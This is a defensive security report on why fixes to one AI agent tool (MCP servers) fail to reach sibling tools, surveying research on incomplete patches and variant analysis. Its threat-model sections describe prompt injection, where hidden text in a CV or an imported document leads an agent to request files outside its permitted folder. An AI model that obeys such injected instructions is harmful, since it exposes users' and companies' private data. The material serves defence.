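# Why safety fixes for one agent tool fail to reach its siblings

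## Agent tools, shared code and the ways a fix can fall short

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks, often over many steps, by calling tools, which are functions that do things like read a file, fetch a web page or run a command. A language model on its own only produces text, but tools let that text have effects outside the conversation. A mistake in a tool's code can therefore give unauthorized people access to files and accounts.

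Developers usually build tools by reusing libraries, imitating tools that already work and following common standards, and a single company may run many tools. Sibling tools share code, a design, a protocol or an owner, so a flaw in one may exist in the others. Developers have often fixed a flaw in one tool, only for someone to find the same flaw later in a sibling.

### What passes between model, application and tool

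People use an agent through an application, such as a desktop assistant or a code editor, which passes messages between the user, the model and the tools. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, describe the sequence for four such applications, including Cursor and Claude Desktop. When the user types a request, the application sends the model its standing instructions, the conversation so far and a list of the available tools with written descriptions. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, such as the name of a file to open. It returns this choice as text, and the application calls the tool, which may contact an outside service such as an email provider. The application then returns the result to the model, which answers the user or picks another tool.

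The result of a tool call therefore reaches the model as text alongside the user's request, and that text may come from a stranger's web page or document. By default, these applications ask the user to confirm each call, but they also offer a mode that skips the question. Li and Gao found that the applications did not independently verify the tool or the inputs that the model returned. The tool's own code is then the last barrier against a bad request.

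The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a widely used standard for connecting AI applications to tools. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released it in November 2024 to replace the custom code that each new data source had required. A program called an MCP server offers tools in a standard format, and any application that follows the protocol can use them. The server may run on the user's own computer or on a remote machine. The MCP documentation describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can discover and call them automatically. According to the specification's *Architecture* (2026) page, the application keeps the full conversation, and servers should not be able to see into one another. This isolation limits what a hostile server can learn, but it also means that each server has to check its own inputs because it cannot rely on a check inside another server.

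A software development kit (SDK) is shared code that developers use to build their own servers or applications. An MCP SDK implements the protocol, and the developer adds the tools. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* announced the specification, the SDKs and a public repository of ready-made servers for services such as Google Drive, Slack and GitHub. Anyone could install these servers or learn from them. In a July release post, the protocol's maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month across their main SDKs (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Li and Gao collected 67,057 MCP servers from six public registries, directories where users look for servers to install.

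### Three tools and the flaws that threaten them

From here on, this report uses the example of an invented company that sells an assistant with three tools, each an MCP server built by a different team. The file reader opens documents in a customer's project folder. The code-repository tool shows a software project's files and history. The document importer turns reports and spreadsheets into text that the model can read. Each tool should open only certain folders and has its own check to enforce that.

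The checks are meant to prevent path traversal, in which someone supplies a file path that leads out of the permitted folder to files elsewhere on the machine, such as those in a payroll folder. According to the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of flaw, this can happen when a program builds a path from outside input without neutralising the parts that redirect it.

Command injection is a similar failure involving commands instead of paths. A program builds a command partly from outside input, and a missing or faulty safeguard lets that input change what the command does. The CWE entry describes it as a common problem in wrapper programs, which provide a new interface to an existing program. Many agent tools are wrappers. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) notes that MCP servers frequently wrap system utilities, and the invented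 code-repository tool would probably wrap Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code.

In prompt injection, an outsider places text in material the agent reads to make the model follow the outsider's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (2025), a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve it. Current models enforce no boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, and David C thinks it very possible that no one will ever fully fix this. If the model can call tools, the blog post says, an attacker could do as much damage as someone with direct access to those tools.

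Data exfiltration means sending private data to someone who should not have it. The agent must have access to private data and a channel to the outside, such as a web request or a message. Li and Gao cite earlier research showing that an untrusted MCP server can extract data from an application that is also connected to trusted servers.

These flaws can combine. An outsider who wants the company's payroll file doesn't need an account there if they can persuade a customer to import a document. Hidden text in the document may lead the agent to request a file outside the project folder, but the attempt fails if the file reader's folder check works. Programmers know how to fix path traversal in ordinary code, but prompt injection has no comparable fix, so the folder check has to work even when an outsider has misled the model.

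### How tools come to be siblings

Shared code is the most direct relation between tools. Suppose the file reader and the document importer use the same outside library to work out where a path really leads. A mistake in that library is then in both tools, even though each team wrote its own check around it. The MCP SDKs are also shared code, and far more products depend on them.

Two tools can share a design without sharing any code. Suppose the file reader checks a path as given in the request, and only afterwards uses the library to find the real location. That order is a mistake, and CWE advises programmers to convert an input to its standard form before validating it. The team behind the code-repository tool copied the file reader's approach in another programming language. Their tool now has the same mistake, but a search for the file reader's code would not find it. The importer's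 team happened to get the order right.

Tools with different authors and no shared code may still follow the same protocol. All three invented tools use MCP, as do thousands of tools from other companies. If the specification omits a precaution or makes it optional, every developer has to think of it separately, and some will not. *Compatibility at a Cost* (2026) examines protocol clauses that SDKs leave unimplemented and lists 1,265 potential risks across ten MCP SDKs. Most of these are candidates from a partly automated analysis, but 20 of the 26 problems the researchers reported have been confirmed.

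Common ownership doesn't itself introduce flaws, but it matters because the owner can inspect all of its tools and usually hears early about a flaw in any of them. An outside researcher who reports a problem in the file reader may not know that the code-repository tool exists, or may have no access to its source. The invented company knows about both tools and can read their source, so it has the best chance of noticing the resemblance, though it may not have made looking for it anyone's job.

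### How a fix falls short

Suppose a researcher reports that the file reader can open a payroll file outside the project folder. The report includes a proof of concept, a demonstration that someone can exploit this flaw. The company releases a fix, the demonstration stops working, and the report is closed. Security problems may remain for several different reasons, which people often confuse.

The fix may be incomplete, blocking the reported route to the flaw but leaving another open. This happens if the file reader's team rejects the form of path used in the demonstration but leaves the check in the wrong place. The team has then missed the root cause, the mistake that makes the flaw possible. CWE warns against relying only on a search for bad inputs, because such a search is likely to miss at least one. A successful test does not prove that the fix is complete. In *x.js*, Afonso, Pereira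 and colleagues (2026) collected flaws in packages for Node.js, a platform for running JavaScript on servers, and reran the exploits against patched versions where these existed. They label a patch valid if it stops the exploit, but caution that a valid patch may not close every variant of the flaw.

A variant is a flaw with the same root cause as a known flaw, or a closely related one, but in another place or reached by another route. Suppose the file reader's team moves the check to the right place. The code-repository tool still checks paths too early, because its team copied the old design and nobody has told them about the report. The file reader's fix is sound, so further testing of the file reader would not reveal the flaw in the code-repository tool. Finding it requires variant analysis, the practice of starting from one known flaw and searching for others like it.

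The patch gap is the time between a fix in shared code and its arrival in the products that use that code. If the outside library has a flaw and its maintainers repair it, the importer, whose check depends on the library, may still ship with last year's version. Its users stay exposed until the company updates the library and they receive the new release. Beer (2022), of Google's security research team Project Zero, described a real case involving Mali graphics processors. Every Mali device the team tested was still vulnerable, and one of the CVE numbers concerned did not appear in any downstream security bulletin. Beer writes that delay by a vendor is arguably worse than delay by a user, since users cannot install a fix that has not reached them. The importer's team needs a reliable list of which products contain which version of the library, but it does not have to design a new repair.

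A regression occurs when a later change undoes a fix and the flaw returns. For example, six months after the repair, a developer tidying up the file reader might move the check back to its old position without knowing why it had been moved. A permanent test that repeats the original demonstration before each release would probably catch this, but it would not protect the code-repository tool.

Researchers can count recurrences, where a package or product has a later flaw of the same class as one already fixed, but they often cannot tell what caused them. Afonso and colleagues measure recurrence in Node.js packages. A recurrence may come from an incomplete fix, a variant elsewhere in the package, a regression, or a new mistake by someone who had never heard of the first flaw. A high recurrence rate is therefore weak evidence for any one of these causes until someone reads the code.

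### What a public notice records

Much of the public evidence about such flaws comes from advisories. An advisory is a notice of one vulnerability that usually lists the affected versions and the version that contains the fix, if there is one. Most advisories have a number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, an international scheme that gives each flaw a shared identifier. The code-hosting site GitHub also issues its own numbers, which begin with GHSA.

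A CWE label, by contrast, records the type of flaw. CWE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* distinguishes a weakness, a condition that can cause trouble in many products, from a vulnerability, an instance of a weakness in a specific product. One CWE entry can therefore apply to many CVE records. The flaws in the file reader and the code-repository tool would both be labeled CWE-22 (path traversal), but each would have its own CVE number.

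The separate numbers follow from the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which bind the organisations that assign CVE numbers. The main test is whether flaws are "independently fixable". The company can repair the file reader without touching the code-repository tool, and the two do not share the vulnerable code, so the rules call for two numbers. A flaw in the library that the file reader and the importer share would get one number. When flaws stem from a common specification, each vulnerable product gets its own number if the specification can be followed securely; otherwise they all share one.

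This system helps customers check whether a particular version needs an update, but it is less helpful for finding sibling tools. A CVE record must name at least one affected product, but it need not list other products built on the same idea. The CWE label provides a partial but unreliable link between them. While assembling 1,738 entries, Afonso and colleagues had to add 111 GitHub advisories with the wrong CWE label and eight with none.

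CVE numbers also don't reliably show how a fix failed. The assigning organisation may give an incomplete fix a new number or keep the old one. A patch gap gets no number of its own, because under the rules a library update is not a new vulnerability and the product's advisory should cite the library's number. Some flaws may never appear in the public record, because disclosure is recommended only when a flaw could cause significant harm or when someone other than the supplier has to act, and is otherwise optional. If the invented company ran its three tools only on its own servers, it could repair a lesser flaw without asking customers to install anything, and might publish nothing. The public record is therefore likely to be less complete for hosted assistants than for software that people install themselves.

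## What ordinary software shows about incomplete and repeated fixes

Researchers have counted failed and repeated fixes in browsers, phones, operating systems and open-source libraries, mostly in software unrelated to AI. Some start from real attacks and check whether the flaw resembled an older one, while others start from published fixes and count how many needed a second attempt. The two approaches produce very different percentages.

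### Old flaws in new attacks

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before a fix is publicly available. Starting in mid-2019, Project Zero, the Google team that tested the Mali fixes, tracked the zero-days found in real attacks and compared them with earlier flaws. Stone reported in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* that 6 of that year's 24 zero-days were closely related to flaws already made public. In some cases, attackers could get a working exploit again by changing only a line or two of code.

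The share was higher two years later. By 15 June 2022 the team knew of 18 zero-days from that year, and Stone (2022) classed at least nine as variants of flaws that developers had already patched. Four of the nine were variants of zero-days from 2021. *The ups and downs of 0-days* (Stone, 2023) counted 17 variants among the 41 zero-days for all of 2022. If the mid-year figures still held, only 8 of the remaining 23 were variants. These numbers are too small for the move from 25% to 50% to 41% to show much of a trend.

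The programme that produced these counts moved from Project Zero to another Google team in 2023, and its later reviews have a different emphasis. *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024) lists 97 zero-days but gives no number of variants among its key findings. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) covers 90 zero-days from 2025 and does not count variants either. The method for counting zero-days also changed, and the 2024 review gives 106 for 2021, compared with 69 in the earlier series. Google's reviews are therefore not a good way to tell whether the share of variants has risen or fallen since 2022.

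Stone also uses "variant" in a broader sense than the one used here. Among the nine cases from early 2022, a Windows flaw and a Chromium flaw resulted from incomplete fixes, and two others were regressions. A flaw in Google's Pixel phones is a variant in the narrow sense because it repeated a Linux bug in a different part of the system.

Internet Explorer had the longest run of related attacks. Between December 2018 and January 2020, Stone writes, the same attackers exploited four flaws of one type in the browser's old scripting engine, using the same method each time. Microsoft's patch for the second flaw did not stop the existing proof of concept. Rerunning it after the patch would have exposed that mistake, but not the fourth flaw, which needed a slightly different trigger.

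The 2020 review also describes a case that closely resembles the sibling-tool problem. Apple and Microsoft had each copied Adobe's font-handling code more than 20 years earlier and developed it separately. In November 2014 Microsoft received a report that its copy mishandled negative numbers in one operation. Six years later attackers exploited a very similar mistake in another operation in Apple's copy. Stone doubts that anyone would have expected Apple to act on Microsoft's fix under the disclosure norms of the time, because the two copies no longer had a common source through which they could both receive fixes. But attackers who studied Microsoft's fix would have had a good hint about where to look.

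### A complete fix that a clean-up undid

In January 2022 Apple fixed a zero-day in WebKit, the engine of its Safari browser. Stone (2022) searched WebKit's change history and found that developers had already fixed the same flaw in February 2013.

The flaw was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. The memory held the saved state of a page in the browser's history. The 2013 developers made the code count references to that state so that the browser would not release it too early. They did this on every code path that led to the mistake, including one that the original report had not mentioned. They also added a test and further protections, and explained the change in detail.

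Two later changes removed the protection. In October 2016 a developer who was reworking WebKit's error handling also changed how one function passed on the saved state, apparently to tidy the code. That made a second function's own reference to the state seem unnecessary, and a change in December 2016 removed it. The December change touched 95 files, adding 1,336 lines and deleting 1,325. Stone thinks it untenable to expect reviewers to work out the security implications of every edit in a change that size. She read the logs as an outsider, so her account of the developers' reasoning is partly inference.

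When Stone tried the 2013 test on the vulnerable version of WebKit, nothing crashed. The test used the route in the original report, which the extra protections still blocked, but the flaw had returned through the other route. A test that repeats the original demonstration would therefore have passed for five years while the flaw was open. To catch it, the developers would have needed a test for each route they had closed.

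### A repair that did not reach the phones

One of the 2022 zero-days in Project Zero's count was an attack on the Pixel 6 through the driver that lets the phone's operating system control its ARM Mali graphics processor. A week before Stone was to speak about it in public, she gave colleagues a preview, and one of them, Jann Horn, began to audit the driver. Within three weeks he had found five more exploitable flaws.

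According to Beer, Project Zero reported the flaws in June and July 2022, and ARM fixed them in July and August and released the repaired source code. Project Zero waited another 30 days, then published its technical reports between late August and mid-September. When the team later checked its test phones, none had the fixes. Beer names Pixel, Samsung, Xiaomi and Oppo among the affected brands.

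ARM had patched the flaws promptly, and a better patch would not have helped. Phone owners were now worse off in one respect, because anyone could read about flaws that the owners had no means of fixing. Google employs the researchers who found the flaws and also sells the Pixel, but this common ownership didn't solve the problem either. The case shows that a patch gap can affect several large manufacturers at once, but not how common such gaps are, because Beer does not say how many phones the team tested. Stone reports multiple cases across Android in 2022 in which users waited so long for patches that attackers could use known flaws as if they were zero-days.

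### How many fixes need a second attempt

A list of attacks leaves out the fixes that worked, so it can't show how often fixes fail. To estimate that, *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017) started with 3,094 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects, taken from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a US government service that adds detail to CVE records.

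For each vulnerability, they searched the project's history for later changes that mentioned the CVE number or the original fix. About 22% of the vulnerabilities had more than one change. They excluded 242 whose changes all came within 24 hours, reasoning that developers had split one fix into pieces. They read a random 50 of the remaining 440 by hand. In 26 of these, the first fix was incomplete. In 17, it had introduced a new error, which they call "regressive" (not the same as a regression). Four belonged to both groups.

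Scaling this up, Li and Paxson estimate that about 7% of security fixes are incomplete and about 5% introduce new errors. In the sample, the median time between an incomplete fix and its follow-up was 181.5 days. They think both percentages are probably too low, because their search could find a second fix only if its developer had mentioned the first, and because some recent failures had not yet been discovered. The 7% estimate also rests on reading only 50 cases, which by a standard calculation leaves an uncertainty of about two percentage points either side.

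A newer study, *A large-scale analysis of the effectiveness of publicly reported security patches* (Woo, Choi and Lee, 2025), found a similar figure using a different method. It used automated analysis to look for supplementary patches to 8,100 security patches from the NVD, and found them for 476, or 5.9%. For 84.6% of those, the public vulnerability databases did not disclose the need for a second patch, so a developer who had copied the code and applied the published fix would have had good reason to think the fix was complete. The study also found 302 incompletely patched pieces of code in the latest versions of 95 popular projects.

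### Why fixes to the Linux kernel fell short

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has many parallel parts, such as separate code for each type of processor, so it is a good place to look for overlooked siblings. In *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched 17 bug trackers and vulnerability databases for the words "incomplete" and "incorrect". After removing duplicates and irrelevant results by hand, they had 26 cases in which a first security fix to the kernel needed correction. They finished this work by August 2022, although the paper is from 2025.

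Liu and colleagues trace the failures to three causes. Some developers treated the symptom of a crash without finding its cause. Others understood the flaw but missed the same problem in similar code. For example, one fix covered several of Linux's file systems but left out another. A third group understood the flaw but made a mistake in the repair. One developer cleared the same field twice instead of clearing two different fields, and the resulting data leak lasted 1,564 days. The study gives examples of each cause but no count, so it doesn't show which is most common.

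The faulty patches were mostly small. On average, the first fix changed 2.3 files and added about 33 lines, and the follow-up changed 2.1 files and added about 26. A few large patches pull these averages up. Small fixes can be incomplete, but without a comparison group of successful kernel fixes, the figures don't show whether size affects the chance that a fix is complete.

Liu and colleagues used a program that reduces each patch to the pattern of its edits to analyze the fixes for 1,615 kernel vulnerabilities. Where a fix had made the same edit in many similar places, they checked by hand for places it had missed, and found two new cases. In one, a 2017 fix had covered twelve families of processor. The following year, developers added support for a thirteenth, reusing existing code but not the fix. Even a thorough search at the time of the report could not have found this case, because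 the code did not yet exist. The other case involved drivers for digital television hardware, several of which had a faulty length check or none. Maintainers had later corrected the missing checks as an ordinary bug, without requesting a CVE number.

The paper also reports that incomplete fixes have become rarer since 2010 and that developers now correct them sooner, but the evidence for both claims is weak. A keyword search finds only failures that someone has noticed and described using the search terms, and a study that ended in 2022 could not include a bad fix from 2020 that takes four years to discover.

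### When one vulnerability has several patches

Qi, Li and Wang (2026) built the largest and most recent of these hand-labelled collections for *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* They started with 25,113 vulnerabilities for which the NVD links to a patch in open-source code, and found that 1,646 (about 6.6%) had more than one patch. Three researchers worked out categories on a sample of 100, then each classified every record separately and discussed their disagreements. A record could belong to more than one category.

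| Reason for more than one patch | What the developers did | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Different branches or projects | Applied the fix separately to each maintained version or related project | 830 |
| Different places in one branch | Patched similar code in several places, one at a time | 30 |
| Workaround, then formal fix | Released a temporary measure first | 16 |
| Fix and documentation | Added change logs, tests or notes separately | 128 |
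| Incomplete fix | Released a first patch that left the flaw open | 641 |
| Bug-introducing fix | Released a first patch that created a new fault | 119 |

About half of the records therefore involve a fix that developers had to apply to several versions or projects, and many of those reflect how a project works more than the quality of its repairs. ImageMagick, an image-processing program, has one multi-patch record for every 3.2 vulnerability fixes, while Linux has one for every 17.8. Qi and colleagues attribute ImageMagick's figure mainly to its maintaining three versions at once. Delay between versions is still a risk, because attackers can read the first patch and look for the same flaw where it hasn't been fixed. In about a quarter of the cases that span branches or projects, more than a day passed between the first patch and the last, and in ten cases the gap was more than 360 days.

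Founders, core developers and early collaborators were responsible for almost all the first patches that introduced a new vulnerability, so experience did not prevent bad patches. Path traversal, the flaw in the invented file reader, ranks seventh among vulnerability types for both single-patch and multi-patch fixes, so these data don't suggest that it is unusually hard to fix with a single patch.

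Qi and colleagues then tested whether existing software could detect that a first patch was not enough. They trained seven machine-learning detectors on ordinary single-patch vulnerabilities and ran them on code from incomplete fixes, as it stood before and after the final patch. The correct label was "vulnerable" for the first version and "safe" for the second. All seven detectors were right less than half the time, while labeling every sample vulnerable would have scored 57% (738 of 1,294). The detectors often gave the same label to the original, partly repaired and fully repaired code, because a patch usually changes only a small part of a function.

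A second test covered flaws that occurred in several places. Two tools, ReDebug and FIRE, derived a pattern for each flaw from its first patch and then searched for it in the locations that developers had patched later. ReDebug found 17% of the remaining flaws, and FIRE found 52%, compared with 90% in its published evaluation. Both raised few false alarms. Qi and colleagues suggest that the tools missed flaws because the locations differed too much from one another. Their measurements fit this explanation, since patches for the same flaw in different branches usually had quite different text. A tool that looks for matching code would probably do even worse on siblings that share only a design.

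These results are weak evidence about what AI can do now. Qi and colleagues left out large language models, whose training data may include the public vulnerabilities and their patches. Most of the detectors they tested are several years old.

### Why the percentages cannot be compared

Google's 41% for 2022 and Li and Paxson's 7% measure different things. Stone's figure for Google is the share of attacks that went back to an older flaw, while Li and Paxson's is the share of security fixes that were incomplete. If developers released 10,000 security fixes and 17 of them left behind a flaw that became one of the year's 41 zero-days, 41% of the zero-days would be related to older flaws, even though fewer than one fix in 500 had led to a zero-day.

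Variants are also likely to be more common among attacked flaws than among flaws in general, because attackers take the path of least resistance, as Beer puts it, and reviving a known flaw can take less work than finding a new one. Google can count only the attacks that someone detects and discloses. If defenders recognise a familiar technique more easily than a new one, the share of variants in Google's count would be higher still, though none of the reviews measures this effect.

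Studies that start from fixes also disagree about what to count. In the multi-patch study, Qi and colleagues counted patches listed under the same CVE entry and found 641 incomplete fixes, or 2.6% of 25,113 vulnerabilities. When Li and Paxson searched project histories as well, the share of vulnerabilities with several changes rose from 11.5% to 22%, so the 2.6% figure doesn't mean that developers have improved since 2017. In the Linux study, 26 cases involve 52 CVE numbers because the follow-up often received its own number. A search for several patches under one number would miss such cases.

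The figures on delay have the same problem. Qi and colleagues give intervals for 518 incomplete fixes, and in 336 of them the last patch came within a day of the first. Li and Paxson excluded such cases before calculating their median of half a year.

Liu and colleagues write that incomplete fixes make up 12% of all security fixes, citing Li and Paxson. They seem to have added the 7% and the 5%. This fits their definition, which includes fixes that introduce new flaws, but it counts fixes in both groups twice. Counting each fix once gives about 11%.

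The percentages based on fixes barely cover sibling tools. If the invented company's first repair to the file reader had left a way to exploit the flaw, Li and Paxson's method might have caught it in the project's history. The same design mistake in the code-repository tool would have a separate CVE number and repository, so Li and Paxson, like Qi and colleagues, would record it as a new flaw with one successful fix. Stone's count could include it, as it included Apple's font code, but only if attackers had used the flaw before a fix existed and someone had noticed its resemblance to the file reader's flaw. The research on AI packages measures recurrence within the same package, so it would also miss the second tool.

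## How security teams search for variants of a known flaw

A company that owns several tools can look for repeated mistakes itself instead of waiting for outsiders to report each one. *Vulnerability hunting with Semmle QL, part 1* (2018) describes how Microsoft's security response team does this. After a flaw is reported, the team finds the root cause and writes a search for code with the same pattern. People check the matches and pass the real flaws to the engineers who own the code. The team reruns the search later because new code may repeat the mistake.

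The US standards agency NIST recommends a similar routine in its Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), a list of practices for software producers and their customers. Practice RV.3 has four tasks for developers: finding the root cause of each vulnerability, watching for patterns in root causes over time, reviewing software for similar vulnerabilities, and changing how they work so that the cause does not recur. The review task, RV.3.3, calls for developers to act "rather than waiting for external reports".

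Task RV.3.3 in NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.1*, finalized in February 2022, is to review "the software" for similar flaws. *SSDF Version 1.2*, a draft released for comment in December 2025 (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), drops the word "the". That might extend the task from the reported product to everything a company makes, but the change log doesn't explain the edit. The draft doesn't specify how far to search or when to stop, and its only example for the task is a reference to the framework's general practices for code review and testing.

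### Establishing the cause

When attackers have used a flaw, Stone recommends analyzing its root cause, its possible variants, its patch, and the technique that turned it into a working attack. The root cause analysis usually has to come first because the variant and patch analyses depend on it.

One of the attacks she counted as variants in 2022 shows how a narrow diagnosis can miss related flaws. Apple had fixed a memory overflow in iOS by checking that a size was below a maximum, but not that it was above a minimum. A team that recorded the cause as "sizes can be too large" would search its other code for missing maximum checks and overlook places that lacked only a minimum check.

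There are also several ways to describe the flaw in the invented company's file reader. The narrowest is that the check lets through one form of path. A better description is that the check runs before the library has worked out the file's real location, which is also true of the code-repository tool. A still broader one is that every team writes its own check, but a search based on that would also turn up the document importer, whose check is correct. Searches based on broader descriptions find more siblings but give people more harmless code to read. Microsoft's Azure security team leans towards broader descriptions and tries to find all the contributing causes of a flaw, whereas root cause analysis often looks for just one.

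### Turning the cause into a search

The Microsoft team used Semmle QL, which GitHub now owns and calls CodeQL. The software converts source code into a database, and an engineer writes a query describing the code to look for.

The team's first example was a faulty check for overflow, which happens when a sum is too large to store. Programmers sometimes add two positive numbers and test whether the result is smaller than one of them, since a sum that overflows wraps round to a low value. But with smaller number types, the compiler widens the numbers before adding them, so the sum never wraps and the test never detects an overflow. This mistake would be hard to find with a text search, because variable names differ and the same line is correct for one type of number and useless for another. The query specified the form of the comparison and the size of the numbers.

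The query matched the original flaw in Chakra, the JavaScript engine of Microsoft's Edge browser, but found no variants there. The team found several by running the query on other parts of Windows. If it had searched only the product named in the report, it would have concluded there were no variants.

Another query searched for misuse of SafeInt, a library that detects overflows. Some programmers did the arithmetic before passing the result to SafeInt, so the overflow might already have happened. The file reader has a similar flaw, since its check comes at the wrong point. This query also produced usable results in several codebases.

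The third example was a use-after-free in Edge. A function obtained a block of memory, called the JavaScript engine, and then used the memory, although a script could have freed it during that call. Many engine functions can end up running a script, so the team had the query find functions that could eventually call the one that runs scripts, instead of listing them by name. The query found four more flaws, all critical.

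GitHub's *Multi-repository variant analysis* (2023) introduced a way to run one query across many projects. GitHub's security researchers had already used it to find new flaws, including some in Android that affected more than 10 million applications. GitHub's current documentation, under the same title, gives a limit of 1,000 repositories per run and says the query runs only on those with a CodeQL database. GitHub's *CodeQL Database Availability* adds that the database must cover the right programming language, so a company must set up CodeQL across its projects before it can search them all.

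These conditions leave gaps that are easy to overlook. In an example from the security company Trail of Bits' *Introducing mrva, a terminal-first approach to CodeQL multi-repo variant analysis* (2025), the software found 916 repositories that it could analyse and discarded 84. A run with no matches would not show whether those 84 contain the flaw. GitHub's stored databases also cover only each project's default branch, usually the newest code, so a search can miss any flaw in older versions that people still use.

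### What each method finds and misses

Text search is fast and needs no database. It works well when developers have copied code with few changes, but it would miss the code-repository tool, whose team rewrote the file reader's design in another language. GitHub (2023) also offers text search as a way to choose which repositories to run a CodeQL query on. This saves time, but the query won't run on any project that the text search left out.

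*Eradicating the Unseen* (2025) describes an automated system that searches open-source projects across GitHub for one path traversal pattern. The system tests whether each match is exploitable, drafts a patch and prepares a report for the maintainers. Testing the matches removes many false alarms, but it can't find flaws that the pattern missed.

A data-flow query traces a value through a program, for example from a request to the command that opens a file. It can find the same mistake under different names and across several functions. It would suit the file reader because it can detect when a path reaches the file system without a check after the library has resolved it. The company would need a separate version for the code-repository tool's language. Such queries can also miss flaws within a single program. Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) note in *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures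 for Automated Patching* that following function calls back from a crash can miss a cause that lies in data shared across the program. Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) point out in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* that source-code analysis also has trouble when a program selects which function to call only as it runs.

A person reading the code can recognise that two tools share a design even when they have no lines of code in common. But reading is slow, and even someone who understands a flaw can miss it in similar code, as some Linux developers did.

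Testing runs the program, so it doesn't depend on how anyone wrote the code. All three invented tools use MCP, so the company could send each of them the same forbidden requests. The tests would reveal only the routes they used. Fuzzing, which runs a program on many altered inputs, covers more routes, but it usually looks for crashes. A file reader that opens the payroll file doesn't crash, so the company would also have to specify which files are off limits. Stone suggests that a team ask why its fuzzers missed a known flaw and change them accordingly.

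### Precision, recall and the flaws nobody flagged

Suppose the invented company now has 12 tools, and 5 of them contain the file reader's mistake. A search flags 8 tools. People read the code of those 8 and confirm the mistake in 4.

| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 5 | 7 | 12 |

Precision is the share of flagged tools that are flawed, here 4 of 8, or 50%. Recall is the share of flawed tools that the search flagged, here 4 of 5, or 80%. Low precision wastes the time of the people checking matches, while low recall leaves customers exposed without anyone at the company being able to tell.

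In practice the team doesn't know that 5 tools are flawed. After reading the 8 flagged tools it can calculate precision, but recall also depends on the 4 tools that nobody has read. Anywhere from none to all of those could be flawed, so the total could be between 4 and 8, and recall between 50% and 100%. The team could truthfully announce that it had investigated every match and fixed every flaw it confirmed, while one flawed tool remained in use.

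With 12 tools, someone can read the 4 that the search didn't flag. A company with 1,000 unflagged tools might read a random 100 of them. If all 100 were sound, there could still be as many as 28 flawed tools among the 1,000, at 95% confidence. The team could also loosen the search so that it flags more tools. Flagging all 12 would raise recall to 100% and lower precision to 42%, but the team would then have to read every tool.

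A team can also test its search on flaws it already knows about. Microsoft's overflow query at least matched the original flaw. But recall on one set of code is a poor guide to recall on another, as FIRE's weaker result in Qi and colleagues' test showed. A company that says it has found every instance of a flaw should therefore also say which tools, versions and languages it searched, and whether anyone checked the code that the search didn't flag.

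### Fixing the matches and keeping them fixed

Microsoft recommends patching all the variants together, since attackers may exploit any that remain. But if the invented company held back the file reader's fix until it finished searching, the file reader's users would stay exposed. Stone acknowledges this tension between speed and completeness. She also suggests that companies show a planned fix to the person who reported the flaw, who can check whether it deals with the root cause.

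Booth and colleagues advise developers to add tests for previously reported vulnerabilities, but many projects don't. When the developer giovannigatti built a benchmark of 20 vulnerabilities in 2026, he planned to use the maintainers' tests, but many fixes came with none. He had an AI model write the tests and kept those that failed on the vulnerable version and passed on the repaired one. This check is a sensible minimum for any regression test, though the WebKit case shows that developers need a separate test for each route to the flaw.

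A stored query can also catch the mistake in a tool built next year, if the company runs the query on the new code. The NIST draft therefore suggests adding automatic checks for known root causes to the software developers use every day.

### AI models as searchers

AI models can look for similar logic without a precise description of the pattern. *Transforming Security Analysis into a Repeatable, Auditable, and Agentic Workflow* (Jain and Yadav, 2025) cites two early successes. Google's Big Sleep agent found an exploitable flaw in the SQLite database that fuzzers had missed because the flaw depended on a particular configuration. A reasoning model also helped a researcher find a critical use-after-free bug in Linux's file-sharing code. Both discoveries date from 2025, and AI systems have found many more flaws since.

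Jain and Yadav work on Windows at Microsoft, where they built a system of AI agents to hunt for variants. The agents start from a recent fix or a known type of flaw, suggest where else it might occur, and look for evidence for and against each suggestion. People review the reports. In one search of functions that read default settings, the agents found one that trusted a size supplied by the caller. The test version of the software checked that size, but customers' copies did not. A sibling function already had the right check, and Microsoft's fix followed the same approach.

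Microsoft was already investigating that flaw when the agents found it. This is good evidence that the agents can recognise a real variant, but their finding did not add to what the company knew. Jain and Yadav say that an extra validation step greatly reduced false alarms in internal tests but give no figures for precision or recall.

Benchmarks can measure recall because their makers know the answers in advance. *HoF-Bench* (2026) collects 95 published vulnerabilities from eight open-source projects, 31 of them involving more than one file. The company AISLE credits all 95 to its own AI systems. A model's score therefore measures its recall on flaws that AI has already found, and its recall on flaws that every AI system has missed could be much lower.

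Models sometimes find a variant of a flaw without being asked to look for one. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) tested AI-written fixes for software that fails to check users' permissions. One case was a flaw in InLong, a data-processing project, that the maintainers had disclosed and fixed in 2023. Some of the AI patches also protected a second route, which had an unknown flaw with the same root cause. The maintainers had missed it for more than three years, even though they had repaired closely related routes. Because only some of the patches protected the second route, a company could not rely on a single attempt to find such a flaw.

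### Checking patches that AI models write

Researchers usually accept an AI-written patch if the original demonstration of the flaw stops working and the project's existing tests still pass. In *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) used 209 vulnerabilities from 20 projects to test whether these checks are enough. Each vulnerability had a new test that the developers had written for their own fix. More than 40% of the AI patches that passed the usual checks failed the developers' test.

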